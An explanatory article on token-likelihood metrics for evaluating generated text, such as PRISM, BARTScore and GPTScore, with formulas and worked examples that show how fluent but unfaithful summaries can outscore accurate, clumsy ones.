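# Token-likelihood evaluation metrics such as GPTScore, and why they can reward fluent but wrong text

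## Automatic evaluation of generated text: basic terms and the main kinds of metric

A token-likelihood metric, or likelihood metric, scores text by the probability that a language model assigns to its words. Researchers use these metrics to evaluate machine-generated summaries, translations and dialogue replies. The best known are BARTScore, from 2021, and GPTScore, from 2023. Both rest on the assumption that a good language model assigns a higher probability to good text than to bad text. But a language model also assigns a high probability to text that merely sounds natural, so a fluent sentence with factual errors can score higher than an accurate but clumsy one. How serious this problem is depends on how the scores work and which other metrics are available.

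### Why machines grade text

Human judgment remains the standard for evaluating generated text. The survey *LLM-based NLG Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difficulty of grading to the nature of the tasks. A news article, for example, has no single correct summary, and a good summary has to cover the main points, stay true to the article and read well. The survey treats human evaluation as always necessary, but it is slow and expensive, and *BLEURT* (Sellam, Das and Parikh, 2020) points out that it does not fit easily into day-to-day model development. For *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), five crowd workers and three experts rated each summary from 16 models on only 100 news articles, which required 12,800 annotations.

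In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,334 papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025 and found that about 95% used automatic metrics. The share with human evaluation fell from 51% to 43% over the period. The share using a language model as a judge, which they count separately from automatic metrics, rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025.

### Fluency and fidelity

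The candidate is the text being evaluated. The source is the input that the candidate should be true to, such as the article to summarise or the sentence to translate. A reference is a trusted answer, usually written by a person, to compare the candidate with. Some metrics need a reference, which takes work to write, and others do not.

Fluency is how natural and grammatical a text is, and a reader can judge it without looking at the source. Fidelity is whether the source or reference supports what the text says. Papers also call fidelity faithfulness, factual consistency or accuracy, and *OpeNLGauge* (2025) treats accuracy as largely a synonym of consistency. Fabbri and colleagues told their raters that a consistent summary contains only statements that follow from the source, and that a fluent one has no formatting problems, fragments or obviously ungrammatical sentences.

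In their data, two models' summaries of the same article failed in opposite ways. The article reported that a guard at Buckingham Palace had slipped on a manhole cover. One summary said that "the entire incident was caught on a manhole cover", which is good English but false. On scales from 1 to 5, the experts gave it an average of 4.7 for fluency and 2.0 for consistency. The other summary said the incident was "caught on camera camera camera" and contained other repetitions. It averaged 1.7 for fluency and 5.0 for consistency.

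### Token probabilities, log-likelihood and perplexity

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common word is usually one token, while a rare one may be several. Given the tokens so far, a model of the kind GPTScore uses assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Generating text means repeatedly choosing the next token based on these probabilities. To score an existing text, the evaluator runs it through the model and records the probability of each token that actually comes next.

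The probability of the whole text is the product of these numbers. Products of many small numbers soon become unmanageably tiny, so evaluators add logarithms instead. Lai, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *DIFFSCORE*, write the sum for a text x of L tokens in the standard way:

log p(x) = Σ log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁), with n running from 1 to L

This sum is the log-likelihood. Each probability is at most 1, so each logarithm is at most 0, and a log-likelihood closer to zero means a more probable text.

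Suppose a model gives the four tokens of "the guard slipped badly" the probabilities 0.2, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Their product is 0.00001. Their natural logarithms are about −1.61, −4.61, −3.00 and −2.30, and the log-likelihood is the sum of these, −11.5. Longer texts tend to have lower totals, whatever their quality, because they add more negative terms. Dividing by the number of tokens removes that particular effect and gives an average of −2.88 per token. Perplexity is the exponential of that average with its sign reversed, here about 17.8, so lower perplexity means more probable text. A perplexity of 17.8 corresponds, on average, to the uncertainty of a choice among 17.8 equally likely tokens at each step.

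The scores so far do not use a source. If the evaluator puts the article about the palace guard before the sentence, the probabilities change: "guard" might go from 0.01 to 0.5 and "slipped" from 0.05 to 0.4. The log-likelihood rises to about −5.5 and the perplexity drops to about 4. The conditional score is the candidate's log-likelihood when the model also has the source in its input, and the text-alone score is its log-likelihood without the source. In this example, "the" and "badly" have the same probabilities in both scores, so even a conditional score partly reflects how ordinary the wording is.

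### Word overlap

Likelihood metrics are one of several families of metric. Lai and colleagues compare their own method with most of those in use: word overlap, comparison of embeddings, trained evaluators and prompted judges. Word overlap is the oldest. BLEU, the usual metric in machine translation, counts how many of the candidate's n-grams (runs of n consecutive words, typically for n from 1 to 4) also occur in the reference, and penalises very short candidates. ROUGE, the usual metric in summarisation, is "recall-oriented", meaning that it counts how much of the reference appears in the candidate. *ROUGE* (2004) describes versions that count n-grams, longer word sequences and word pairs. Neither BLEU nor ROUGE measures meaning. In an example from *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019), the reference is "people like foreign cars", and BLEU rates "people like visiting places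 abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars".

### BERTScore and the comparison of embeddings

BERTScore is the standard embedding-based metric. Zhang and colleagues designed it to give credit for paraphrase, so it matches the candidate against a reference by looking for similar vectors rather than identical words.

The first step is to run both texts through a model such as BERT, which turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers). Google researchers trained BERT to fill in hidden words from the words on both sides. Its vectors are contextual, meaning "bank" gets one vector in a sentence about rivers and another in a sentence about loans.

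The metric then computes the cosine similarity between every token of the reference and every token of the candidate. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For each token, the metric keeps only the best match in the other text. Several tokens may share the same best match.

Averaging the best matches over the tokens of the reference gives recall, or how much of the reference the candidate covers. The average over the tokens of the candidate is precision, or how much of the candidate has a counterpart in the reference. The F-measure combines the two:

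F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For example, the reference might be "imported cars" and the candidate "foreign cars sell". If the similarity is 0.8 between "imported" and "foreign", 0.95 between the two occurrences of "cars", and 0.4 between "sell" and its best match, then recall is (0.8 + 0.95) / 2, or 0.875. Precision is (0.8 + 0.95 + 0.4) / 3, or about 0.72, which is lower because "sell" has no close match in the reference. F is about 0.79.

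Zhang and colleagues add two optional refinements. The first weights tokens by rarity, so that a match on "cars" counts for more than a match on "the". The second rescales the scores, which in practice fall within a narrow range. The researchers computed the average score b of a million pairs of random, unrelated sentences and replaced each score R with (R − b) / (1 − b). This makes the scores easier to read without changing the ranking of candidates.

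BERTScore does not use the probability of the candidate, so a sentence gains nothing from being bland and natural unless the reference resembles it. However, the metric requires a reference, and it judges fidelity by similarity to that one answer rather than to the source.

### Trained evaluators

A trained evaluator is a model that learns from labelled examples to output a quality score. The labels matter more here than the architecture because they determine what the score can mean.

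BLEURT learns to predict human ratings. Sellam and colleagues added a single layer to BERT that turns its vector for a reference and candidate together into a number, and trained the whole model to bring that number close to the rating people had given. Ratings are scarce, often a few thousand examples, so before this step they trained the model on sentence pairs that people had not rated. They made these pairs by taking 1.8 million passages from Wikipedia and creating about 6.5 million altered versions, using BERT to fill in gaps, translating sentences into another language and back, and dropping words. The model learned to predict signals that need no human rater, including BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore values and whether one sentence logically follows from the other. One group of signals was a likelihood score, the length-normalised log-probability that one sentence is a back-translation of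 the other.

COMET, a metric for translation, is also trained on human judgments, but it uses the source sentence as well as the candidate and the reference. Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *COMET*, encoded all three with a multilingual model that represents sentences from different languages as vectors in one shared space. They trained three versions on different kinds of judgment. The first learned to estimate how much editing a person needed to repair a translation. The second learned from trained annotators, who marked errors of style, fluency and accuracy; a major error counted five times as much as a minor one, and a critical error ten times. The third learned from rankings, which show only that one translation is better than another, and training pulled the better translation closer to the source and reference than the worse one. Because the second version's score combines fluency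 and accuracy errors in one total, a user cannot tell which kind caused a low score.

UniEval keeps them apart by using questions. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation*, turned each aspect of quality into a question with a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a text is a coherent summary of the document. The score is the share of "Yes" in the probability that the model gives to the two answers:

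score = P("Yes") / (P("Yes") + P("No"))

UniEval was trained without human ratings of quality. The model first learned from 185,523 yes-or-no examples from related tasks, such as judging whether one statement follows from another or whether a sentence is acceptable English. It then learned from reference texts and deliberately damaged copies of them, with "Yes" as the right answer for the originals and "No" for the copies. The copies for fluency had a stretch of words repeated, deleted or shuffled, while those for consistency had antonyms swapped in, numbers changed and names replaced. UniEval therefore learned to identify inconsistent summaries largely by local edits of this kind.

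AlignScore, which Zha and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures fidelity only. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (Wang, Kulkarni and Qi, 2024) reports that AlignScore's training set has 4.7 million examples from seven existing tasks: natural language inference (deciding whether one statement follows from another), question answering, fact verification, paraphrase, semantic similarity, information retrieval and summarisation. Each example pairs a context with a claim and a label for how well they agree. To score a long text, AlignScore splits the source into chunks of roughly 350 tokens and the candidate into sentences. It scores every sentence against every chunk, keeps the highest score for each sentence, and averages those scores. A summary whose three sentences get 0.95, 0.9 and 0.1 would score 0.65, because the two accurate sentences partly offset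 the false third one.

### Prompted judges

A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model given written instructions to rate or compare texts, much as a human rater would be. Gao and colleagues describe judges that give ratings, choose the better of two texts, rank a whole set, answer yes-or-no questions or list errors.

*G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for metrics that ask a model to rate text. The prompt describes the task and defines one criterion, such as coherence on a scale from 1 to 5. The model uses this prompt to write a list of evaluation steps. It then receives the prompt, the steps, the source and the candidate, followed by a form with a blank for the rating.

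Taking the single digit that the model writes into the blank worked poorly, for two reasons that Liu and colleagues identify. On some tasks one digit, often 3, dominates. And the model nearly always writes whole numbers, which leaves many texts tied. So G-Eval takes the average of all possible ratings, each weighted by its probability:

score = Σ p(s) × s, with s running over the possible ratings

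If the model gives probability 0.2 to a rating of 2, 0.5 to 3 and 0.3 to 4, the score is 0.4 + 1.5 + 1.2, or 3.1. Another text whose most likely rating is also 3 could score 2.8. GPT-4's token probabilities were not available at the time, so the authors estimated them by sampling 20 answers and counting how often each rating appeared.

G-Eval and GPTScore thus both use a language model's output probabilities, but they use the probabilities of different text. Liu and colleagues illustrate G-Eval with an article about a row between Paul Merson and the footballer Andros Townsend, who had come on as a late substitute. The candidate summary includes the words "Paul merson was brought on with only seven minutes remaining", which are fluent but name the wrong man. GPTScore would use the probability of those words. G-Eval gives the model the article and the summary as input, then uses the probabilities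 of the possible verdicts, the digits 1 to 5. The probability of the summary's own words never enters the formula, so in principle the model can be nearly certain that a very improbable sentence deserves a 5. UniEval also uses the probability of a verdict, in its case "Yes". A model may still favour smooth writing when it chooses a verdict, so leaving the candidate's probability out of the formula does not guarantee that the verdict is independent of it.

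### Meta-evaluation: grading the graders

Researchers test a metric by comparing its scores with human ratings of the same texts, which they call meta-evaluation. They usually measure agreement with a correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 (perfect disagreement) to +1 (perfect agreement). Three coefficients are in common use, and *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (2020) explains how they differ.

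Pearson's coefficient measures how closely the points lie along a straight line when one plots the metric's scores against the human ratings. Spearman's replaces both sets of numbers by their ranks and then computes Pearson's coefficient on the ranks, so that only the order counts. Kendall's coefficient, τ, also uses only order, but works through pairs of texts:

τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / (concordant pairs + discordant pairs)

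A pair is concordant if the metric and the humans prefer the same text, and discordant if they prefer different ones. Five texts make ten pairs, so if eight are concordant and two are discordant, τ is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Ties need a separate rule. The version of τ that Rei and colleagues adopted from the 2019 WMT competition, a yearly contest for translation metrics, counts a pair as discordant if the metric gives both translations the same score.

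The choice of correlation coefficient can affect how good a metric appears. If a metric ranks every text in the same order as human ratings but the relationship is curved, Spearman and Kendall will equal 1 and Pearson will be lower. This can happen with likelihood metrics because a log-likelihood can fall without limit, while human ratings cannot go below 1. However, Spearman and Kendall heavily penalize a metric for reversing two systems of almost equal quality, which is why WMT switched to Pearson in 2014 for comparing systems.

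Correlation with human ratings can be measured at segment level or system level. At segment level, each text, such as one translated sentence or one summary, has its own metric score and human rating. At system level, each translation or summarisation program gets one score, the average over all its outputs. A metric can do well at system level but be unreliable on individual texts, because errors in both directions cancel in the average. Segment-level figures also differ in how they are calculated, as researchers may pool all texts together or compare only candidates for the same source. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (2024) combines the three coefficients with four ways of grouping the data, giving twelve measures that a paper might mean by "correlation with human judgment". Practice is still changing. IWSLT's *Speech Translation Metrics track* for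 2026 uses a variant of Kendall's τ to test whether a metric picks out the best translation of a given source, and soft pairwise accuracy to test how well it ranks systems.

A metric's correlation with human ratings is only meaningful if the ratings are reliable. In SummEval, the average scores from crowd workers and experts had a correlation close to 0. The crowd workers tended to give a summary much the same score on every scale. For example, they rated the fluent but false summary about the manhole cover 3.4 for both fluency and consistency. The experts did not agree well at first either. Their agreement coefficient, where 1 is perfect, was 0.41 after the first round and reached 0.71 only after they reviewed the summaries they disagreed on most.

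Among the systems in SummEval, those with higher fluency ratings also tend to have higher ratings for consistency with the source. The experts gave T5, one of the stronger models, an average of 4.93 on both, while the model with the lowest consistency, 3.27, also had the lowest fluency, 3.65. Even with careful ratings, a metric that measured only fluency would correlate fairly well with the consistency ratings at the system level, a problem that bears directly on likelihood metrics.

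## How GPTScore and related metrics turn token probabilities into a score

PRISM, BARTScore and GPTScore all give a language model one text as input and measure the log-likelihood it assigns to a second text. The user has to choose which text to input, which text to score, which model to use, and whether to sum or average the token log-probabilities. The three metrics, published between 2020 and 2023, differ in these choices.

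### PRISM: translation scored as paraphrase

Thompson and Post (2020), in *Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation in Many Languages via Zero-Shot Paraphrasing*, built PRISM ("Probability is the metric") to evaluate translations. PRISM gives a model the human reference and scores a candidate translation by the probability the model assigns to it as a paraphrase of that reference. This assumes that a better translation is a more probable paraphrase.

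Thompson and Post regard an exact copy of the reference as the best possible translation. This rules out an ordinary paraphrasing model, which is trained to change the wording. Instead, they trained a translation model with about 745 million parameters on 99.8 million sentence pairs in 39 languages, then had it "translate" from a language into itself, such as Czech to Czech, which it had never done in training. A translation model learns to preserve meaning and is not rewarded for rewording, so its most probable output is close to a copy of the input. *Trained MT Metrics Learn to Cope with Machine-translated References* (2023) calls this preference for copies especially useful for a reference-based metric.

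Thompson and Post consider two ways of combining the token probabilities:

G(y | x) = Σ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x), with t running from 1 to |y|

H(y | x) = G(y | x) / |y|

Here x is the input, y is the text to score, yₜ is its t-th token and |y| is its number of tokens. G is the total log-likelihood and H is the average per token.

Thompson and Post print the log-probability of every token in five candidates for the reference "Jason went to school at the University of Madrid." The totals and averages are as follows, counting the full stop and an end marker as tokens:

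| Candidate | Total (G) | Average (H) |
|---|---|---|
| Jason went to school at the University of Madrid. | −1.44 | −0.13 |
| Jason attended the University of Madrid. | −4.59 | −0.57 |
| Jason will go to school at the University of Madrid. | −11.89 | −0.99 |
| Jason went to school at the University of Berlin. | −11.69 | −1.06 |
| Jason went school at University of Madrid. | −12.90 | −1.43 |

The reference clearly affects the model's probabilities. The word "Berlin" alone has a loss of 10.34, while the harmless substitution "attended" has a loss of 2.01. But the last candidate, which is clumsy but gets every fact right, scores lower than the one that names the wrong city. It omits two small words, and the tokens that follow the gaps have losses of 7.21 and 4.81. The evaluator adds all the losses together, so the total does not show whether a loss came from grammar or from a false statement.

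The final PRISM metric averages H for the candidate given the reference and H for the reference given the candidate. Thompson and Post added the second term because they noticed that the model penalises omissions less than additions. When no reference is available, they score the candidate given the source sentence. Using references improved the results substantially and let PRISM rank systems that translate much better than its own model.

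### BARTScore and its directions

Yuan, Neubig and Liu (2021) extended the idea beyond translation in *BARTScore*. A paraphrase has the same meaning as the original, but a summary leaves out most of its source, so they made a looser assumption, that a model trained to turn one text into another will assign higher probabilities when the candidate is better, whether the candidate is the input or the output.

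They also used an existing model instead of training one from scratch. BART learned to restore damaged text. One half of it, the encoder, processes the input, and the other half, the decoder, produces the output token by token. The formula is:

BARTScore = Σ ωₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x, θ), with t running from 1 to m

As before, x is the input and y the text to score, which here has m tokens. θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training. ωₜ is a weight that could make some tokens count more than others. Yuan and colleagues tried ignoring very common words, giving rare words more weight, and weighting each token by its prior probability. They kept equal weights because none of these did better.

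The texts that take the places of x and y determine the direction of the score:

| Direction | Name | What it is meant to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Source → candidate | Faithfulness | Whether the candidate could come from the source; also coherence and fluency |
| Reference → candidate | Precision | Whether the candidate could come from the reference |
| Candidate → reference | Recall | How much of the reference's content the candidate covers |
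| Both of the last two | F score | Overall overlap in meaning with the reference |

The F score is a plain average of precision and recall, unlike the F-measure in BERTScore.

In the candidate-to-reference direction, the metric scores the words of the reference, given the candidate as input. If a summary of a medical trial leaves out the number of patients, the model assigns that number a lower probability in the reference, and the score falls. The candidate's wording matters only insofar as it helps the model predict the reference, so awkward phrasing isn't directly penalized. The drawback is that someone has to write a reference.

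Yuan and colleagues used the source-to-candidate direction, which needs no reference, to predict human ratings of coherence, fluency and factuality. The formula is the same for each quality, so a summary gets the same score for all three.

Yuan and colleagues adapted the metric to specific tasks in two ways. The first was to use a version of BART further trained on news summaries. In some tests they also trained it on 30,000 paraphrases, which took less than an hour on two graphics cards. The second was to add a short phrase between the input and the scored text, such as "in summary" before a summary or "in other words" before a paraphrase. For summaries, they collected 70 such phrases and averaged the resulting scores.

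### GPTScore and its instructions

Fu, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *GPTScore*, replaced these short phrases with instructions that name the quality to evaluate. Their central assumption is that a model "will assign a higher probability of high-quality generated text" when it follows an instruction and a context. The formula is:

GPTScore(h | d, a, S) = Σ wₜ log p(hₜ | h₁, …, hₜ₋₁, T(d, a, S), θ), with t running from 1 to m

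The candidate text is h, with tokens h₁ to hₘ. The task description is d, the definition of the aspect is a, and the context is S, which is either the source or a reference. The prompt template T combines d, a and S into one text. The weight of each token is wₜ, again equal for all tokens, and the model's parameters are θ.

The task description states how the candidate text was produced, for example by summarizing an article. The aspect definition describes the quality being scored, usually as a question. For fluency, the question is "Is the generated text well-written and grammatical?", and for factuality, it is whether the text preserves the source's factual statements. Fu and colleagues wrote definitions for 22 aspects, including whether a chatbot has a likeable personality.

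The template then condenses the description and the definition into an instruction. Fu, Ng and colleagues (2024) print the template for the fluency of summaries in full in the conference version of *GPTScore*:

> Generate a fluent and grammatical summary for the following text: {Text} Tl;dr {Summary}

The article goes into the first slot and the candidate into the second. "Tl;dr" ("too long; didn't read") is internet shorthand that often introduces a summary, and OpenAI used it in its example prompts for GPT-3. The fluency template shortens the question that defines fluency to "fluent and grammatical", while the consistency template uses "factually consistent" instead. With either template, the score is the log-likelihood of the same candidate given the same article and almost the same instruction.

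For translation, Fu and colleagues followed PRISM and treated the task as paraphrase. Their prompt begins with an instruction to rewrite the text "with its core information and consistent facts". It then gives either the reference or the candidate, followed by "In other words" and the other text, which the model scores.

The evaluator can also put a few worked examples, each pairing a text with a good output for it, before the case being scored. Fu and colleagues call these demonstrations and tried up to 12 in their translation experiments.

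In the last step, the model processes the completed template and assigns probabilities to the tokens of the candidate already placed after "Tl;dr", instead of writing its own summary there. Thompson and Post call this force-decoding. The instruction and the article affect these probabilities, but the sum includes only the candidate's tokens.

Fu and colleagues tested the method with 19 models from 2019 to 2022. The models came from four families (GPT-2, GPT-3, OPT and FLAN-T5) and had 80 million to 175 billion parameters. Chat models need more care because the software around them normally adds markers that show who is speaking. The documentation for Inspect, an evaluation tool from the UK's AI Security Institute, recommends sending raw text without these markers when measuring perplexity, because the markers would distort the probabilities. The documentation's example requests the probabilities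 of the supplied text and lets the model generate only one new token.

### A worked example

Suppose the source says that a trial enrolled 400 patients and the drug did not lower the death rate. Candidate A is "Deaths among the 400 were by the drug not lowered", which is true but clumsy. Candidate B is "The drug lowered the death rate among the 400 patients", which is fluent but false. The tables below use invented probabilities and treat each word as one token. The model's input contains the source but no instruction about quality. Adding GPTScore's instruction would change the probabilities but not how the score is calculated.

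| Candidate A | Deaths | among | the | 400 | were | by | the | drug | not | lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability (invented) | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Logarithm | −3.00 | −0.92 | −0.36 | −0.51 | −0.92 | −4.61 | −0.51 | −0.36 | −2.30 | −0.51 |

| Candidate B | The | drug | lowered | the | death | rate | among | the | 400 | patients |
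|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability (invented) | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Logarithm | −0.92 | −0.69 | −4.61 | −0.36 | −0.51 | −0.11 | −1.61 | −0.69 | −0.22 | −0.22 |

The logarithms add up to about −14.0 for A and −9.9 for B, so B gets the better score. The model assigns B about 57 times the probability it assigns A.

In this example the model penalises the false statement. "Lowered" has a probability of only 0.01 in B because it contradicts the source. But "by" in A has the same probability merely because it is an odd word there, and A loses several more points on "Deaths" and "not". B loses many points on only one word and few on the rest, because the rest is ordinary English about a drug trial.

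### Sum or average

A and B have ten tokens each, so dividing by length gives averages of −1.40 and −0.99 and does not change their order. When candidates differ in length, using an average instead of a sum can reverse the ranking. In PRISM's examples about Jason, the sentence about Berlin has a slightly better total than the one with "will go" but a worse average, because it is one token shorter.

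The effect can be much larger. Suppose a third summary of the trial is "The drug failed", and its words have the invented probabilities 0.4, 0.5 and 0.02. Its total is −5.5, higher than B's −9.9, so a sum would rank this short, true summary first. Its average is −1.84, lower than B's −0.99, so an average would rank the false summary first.

EleutherAI, a research group that maintains a widely used evaluation tool, notes that scoring multiple-choice answers with sums creates the same bias towards short texts. A plain sum gives an advantage to a summary that leaves out most of the article.

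Averaging removes that advantage but lets padding raise a score. If B ends with the extra words "in the trial", with probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9, the total falls from −9.9 to −10.8. The average improves from −0.99 to −0.83, although the sentence is no more accurate or informative. Any addition that is easier to predict than the rest of the text has this effect.

Averages also depend on how a model splits text into tokens. EleutherAI points out that two models can assign the same log-likelihood to every text and still produce different averages. A sentence with a log-likelihood of −12 has an average of −2.0 if a model splits it into six tokens, and −1.5 if a model splits it into eight. A user can compare candidates under one model, but the raw averages of two models are on different scales.

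PRISM's formula divides by length. The BARTScore paper gives a weighted sum without that division, but the released code computes an average. In *bart_score.py*, a single pass through the model yields the negative log-probability of each token in the scored text. The program adds these up, divides by the number of tokens and reverses the sign. It also cuts each text off after 1,024 tokens, so anything further down a long article cannot affect the candidate's score.

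GPTScore's formula is also a weighted sum, and Fu and colleagues write that they "treat each token equally". That could mean giving every token a weight of 1, which produces a sum, or a weight of 1/m, where m is the number of tokens, which produces an average. Implementers have to choose between the two, and their choice can change how the metric ranks the same summaries. LM-Polygraph, a later software library, uses the average. Its *Source code for lm_polygraph.generation_metrics.model_score* puts the word "Paraphrase" and the reference into a prompt, adds up the candidate's log-probabilities and divides by the candidate's length.

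### Scoring the text or scoring the verdict

With GPTScore's templates for summaries, the evaluator measures how probable a text is, given that it is good. An evaluator can also measure how probable the verdict "good" is, given the text. Kreiss, Zelikman and colleagues (2023) tried both in *ContextRef*, on image descriptions of the kind that websites provide for people who cannot see the images.

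In the first method, the model received the image, the text of the article around it and the words "High quality, accessible, image description:". The score was based on the probability of the description that followed. In the second, the prompt included the description and asked for a rating from 1 to 5, and the score was based on the probability of the answer "5". In initial experiments, the second method's correlation with human ratings was at most about half that of the first, so the researchers continued with the first. They also compared ways of combining the token probabilities, and for most models a per-token average over the whole sequence, including the prompt, worked best.

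Bayes' rule shows how the two methods are related:

log p(text | good, source) = log p(good | text, source) + log p(text | source) − log p(good | source)

The last term is the same for all candidates with the same source, so it does not affect their ranking. For ranking, the first method is therefore equivalent to the second plus the ordinary conditional score. In the drug-trial example, the conditional score gives B a lead of about 4 points. For A to overtake B, the verdict "good" would have to be more than 57 times as probable for A as for B. The equation is exact only if all the probabilities come from one consistent distribution. The probabilities a language model produces from two differently worded prompts will satisfy it only roughly.

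ContextRef obtained its poor result for verdicts with models from 2023. The best-performing versions used language models with 0.7 to 11 billion parameters, and the score used only the probability of a "5". G-Eval, from the same year, used the much stronger GPT-4 and averaged over all possible ratings. The ContextRef comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well today's models judge text when prompted.

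GPTScore uses both methods. For dialogue, the template contains a conversation and a question, such as whether the AI's responses are interesting, and ends with "Answer: Yes." Fu and colleagues describe this as turning the task into yes-or-no question answering. As in UniEval, the score is then based on the probability of a verdict rather than of the chatbot's own words, so GPTScore's dialogue results are not evidence that good replies are probable.

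### What the metrics offered their users

A stated advantage of all three metrics is that they need no human ratings for training. Thompson and Post noted that such ratings do not exist for many languages and subject areas, which limits metrics trained on them, such as BLEURT and COMET. PRISM still needs a large translation model, but that model is trained on ordinary translations.

The GPTScore code repository lists three advantages of the metric: it is "customizable", "multifaceted" and "training-free". To evaluate a new aspect, a user writes a definition and a template, and one model can handle all the aspects. Fu and colleagues contrast GPTScore with BARTScore, which needs further training on each kind of task to perform at its best. GPTScore avoids that step, although its optional demonstrations require a handful of good examples. However, a score requested for a particular aspect may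 not measure that aspect, because every version of the template for summaries yields the log-likelihood of the same words.

Scoring also takes little compute, because the model can process all the tokens of an existing candidate in one pass, while writing a text of the same length takes one step per token. Extra directions and prompts require more passes. PRISM needs two for each candidate, and BARTScore needs 70 when it uses all 70 phrases for summaries. A prompted judge has to generate its answer, sometimes many times, as G-Eval did with GPT-4. But a judge can work without token probabilities, whereas likelihood metrics cannot run on a model whose provider does not reveal the probabilities of text the user supplies.

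## Why a probable text need not be a faithful one

A candidate's conditional score is the sum of two quantities, and only one of them depends on the source:

log p(text | source) = log p(text) + PMI

The first term on the right is the text-alone score, which measures how ordinary the text is. The second is the pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much the source raises the text's probability. PMI is defined as the conditional score minus the text-alone score, so the identity holds for every text and every model. A likelihood metric reports only the sum of the two terms.

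In the drug-trial example, the clumsy true summary A scored about −14 and the fluent false summary B about −10. With invented text-alone scores, the totals might break down like this:

| Candidate | Text-alone score | PMI | Conditional score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (true, clumsy) | −32 | +18 | −14 |
| B (false, fluent) | −20 | +10 | −10 |

The source makes A about 66 million times as probable and B only about 22,000 times as probable. B still scores higher because its text-alone score is 12 above A's, while A's PMI is only 8 above B's.

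PMI is also an imperfect measure of fidelity, because it rewards text for staying on topic. B contradicts the source but still has a PMI of 10, because an article about a drug, a death rate and 400 patients makes those words more likely even in a false sentence. Some corrected metrics subtract the text-alone score, which removes the reward for ordinary wording but not the reward for staying on topic.

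A news summary that is likely on its own may get a high score even if it has little to do with the article, as Tam, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2022) explain in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Large Language Models Through News Summarization*. Rudd, Andrews and Tully (2025) give a hypothetical example in *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems*. A system asked about the purpose and outcomes of the Apollo 11 mission replies that the mission led to advances in aircraft design and airline safety. The reply is irrelevant, but it is grammatical and sounds plausible, so the model that wrote it might well give it a low perplexity.

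### When ordinary wording is a useful clue

The text-alone score can also help a metric. *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) scored captions by their probability given an image, with the image serving as the source. Some of the test sets contain false captions made by shuffling words, such as "a white duck the its wings while in water spreads". A model that ignored the image could often pick out the right caption because the wrong ones were not well-formed English. Other test sets contain natural false captions. For a picture of people posing in a kitchen, the text-alone score slightly favors the false caption "people are cooking in a kitchen" over the true one.

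Lin and colleagues use Bayes' rule to find the best score in each case. They assume that captions relate to images in the same way in the test as in training, and that only the frequency of the captions may change. If the candidates are distributed like the training text, the ordinary conditional score is optimal. If all candidates are equally likely beforehand, the optimal score is the ratio of the conditional probability to the probability of the text alone, and the logarithm of this ratio is PMI. Summaries from strong models are nearly always fluent, so their errors resemble the kitchen caption more than the shuffled duck.

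The text-alone score reflects how familiar the content is as well as how fluently it is written. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) treats the probability of a sentence as depending on how likely anyone is to express that message and whether the writer makes an error in expressing it. A probable message can outweigh an error. For example, GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the correct "The moons emerge", since people rarely write about more than one moon. Similarly, if an article reports something surprising, a summary that replaces the surprise with what usually happens gets a higher text-alone score.

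Hu and colleagues conclude that comparing the probabilities of two sentences helps show which is grammatical only when the sentences carry nearly the same message. In their tests on 280,000 English and Chinese sentence pairs, probability separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly when the sentences were not matched in this way. Judging fidelity by probability is at least as difficult, because two summaries of an article usually differ in content, length and style.

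### How averaging dilutes an error

A false statement often depends on a single token, such as a name, a number or "not". If the probability of that token falls from 0.5 to 0.01, the text's log-likelihood falls by log(0.5/0.01), or 3.9. In a summary of 100 tokens, this lowers the average log-likelihood per token by only 0.04.

Suppose an accurate summary and an inaccurate one have the same length, but the accurate one uses five unusual but correct words. Each has a probability of 0.2 where a more common word would have had 0.5, which lowers the summary's log-probability by 0.92 per word (using natural logs) and 4.6 in total. If the two summaries are otherwise equal, the accurate one gets the lower score.

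The false summary ranks first by both sum and average, so averaging does not cause that ranking. Averaging does make the penalty for an error depend on the length of the text. The same false token lowers the average by 0.39 in a ten-token sentence and by 0.004 in a 1,000-token report, although a wrong dose is just as wrong in the report. A user who accepts every text above some minimum average can therefore catch the error in the sentence but miss it in the report.

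Summing the log-probabilities keeps the full penalty of 3.9 for the false token, but in a longer text, harmless choices of wording make the total vary more, so the penalty is harder to detect. As a rough model, suppose these choices shift each token's log-probability independently, with a standard deviation of 1. Over 100 tokens, the total then has a standard deviation of 10, more than twice the penalty. Over ten tokens, it is about 3.2, which is less than the penalty, so the error is a little easier to detect.

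Repeating an error can also add little to the penalty. In another made-up answer from Rudd and colleagues, Apollo 11 lands on Mars, and the astronauts collect Martian samples and set up experiments on the Martian surface. Once "Mars" is in the text, the model no longer gives "Martian" a very low probability. The answer contains several false statements, but most of the penalty may come from the first.

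### One meaning, many wordings

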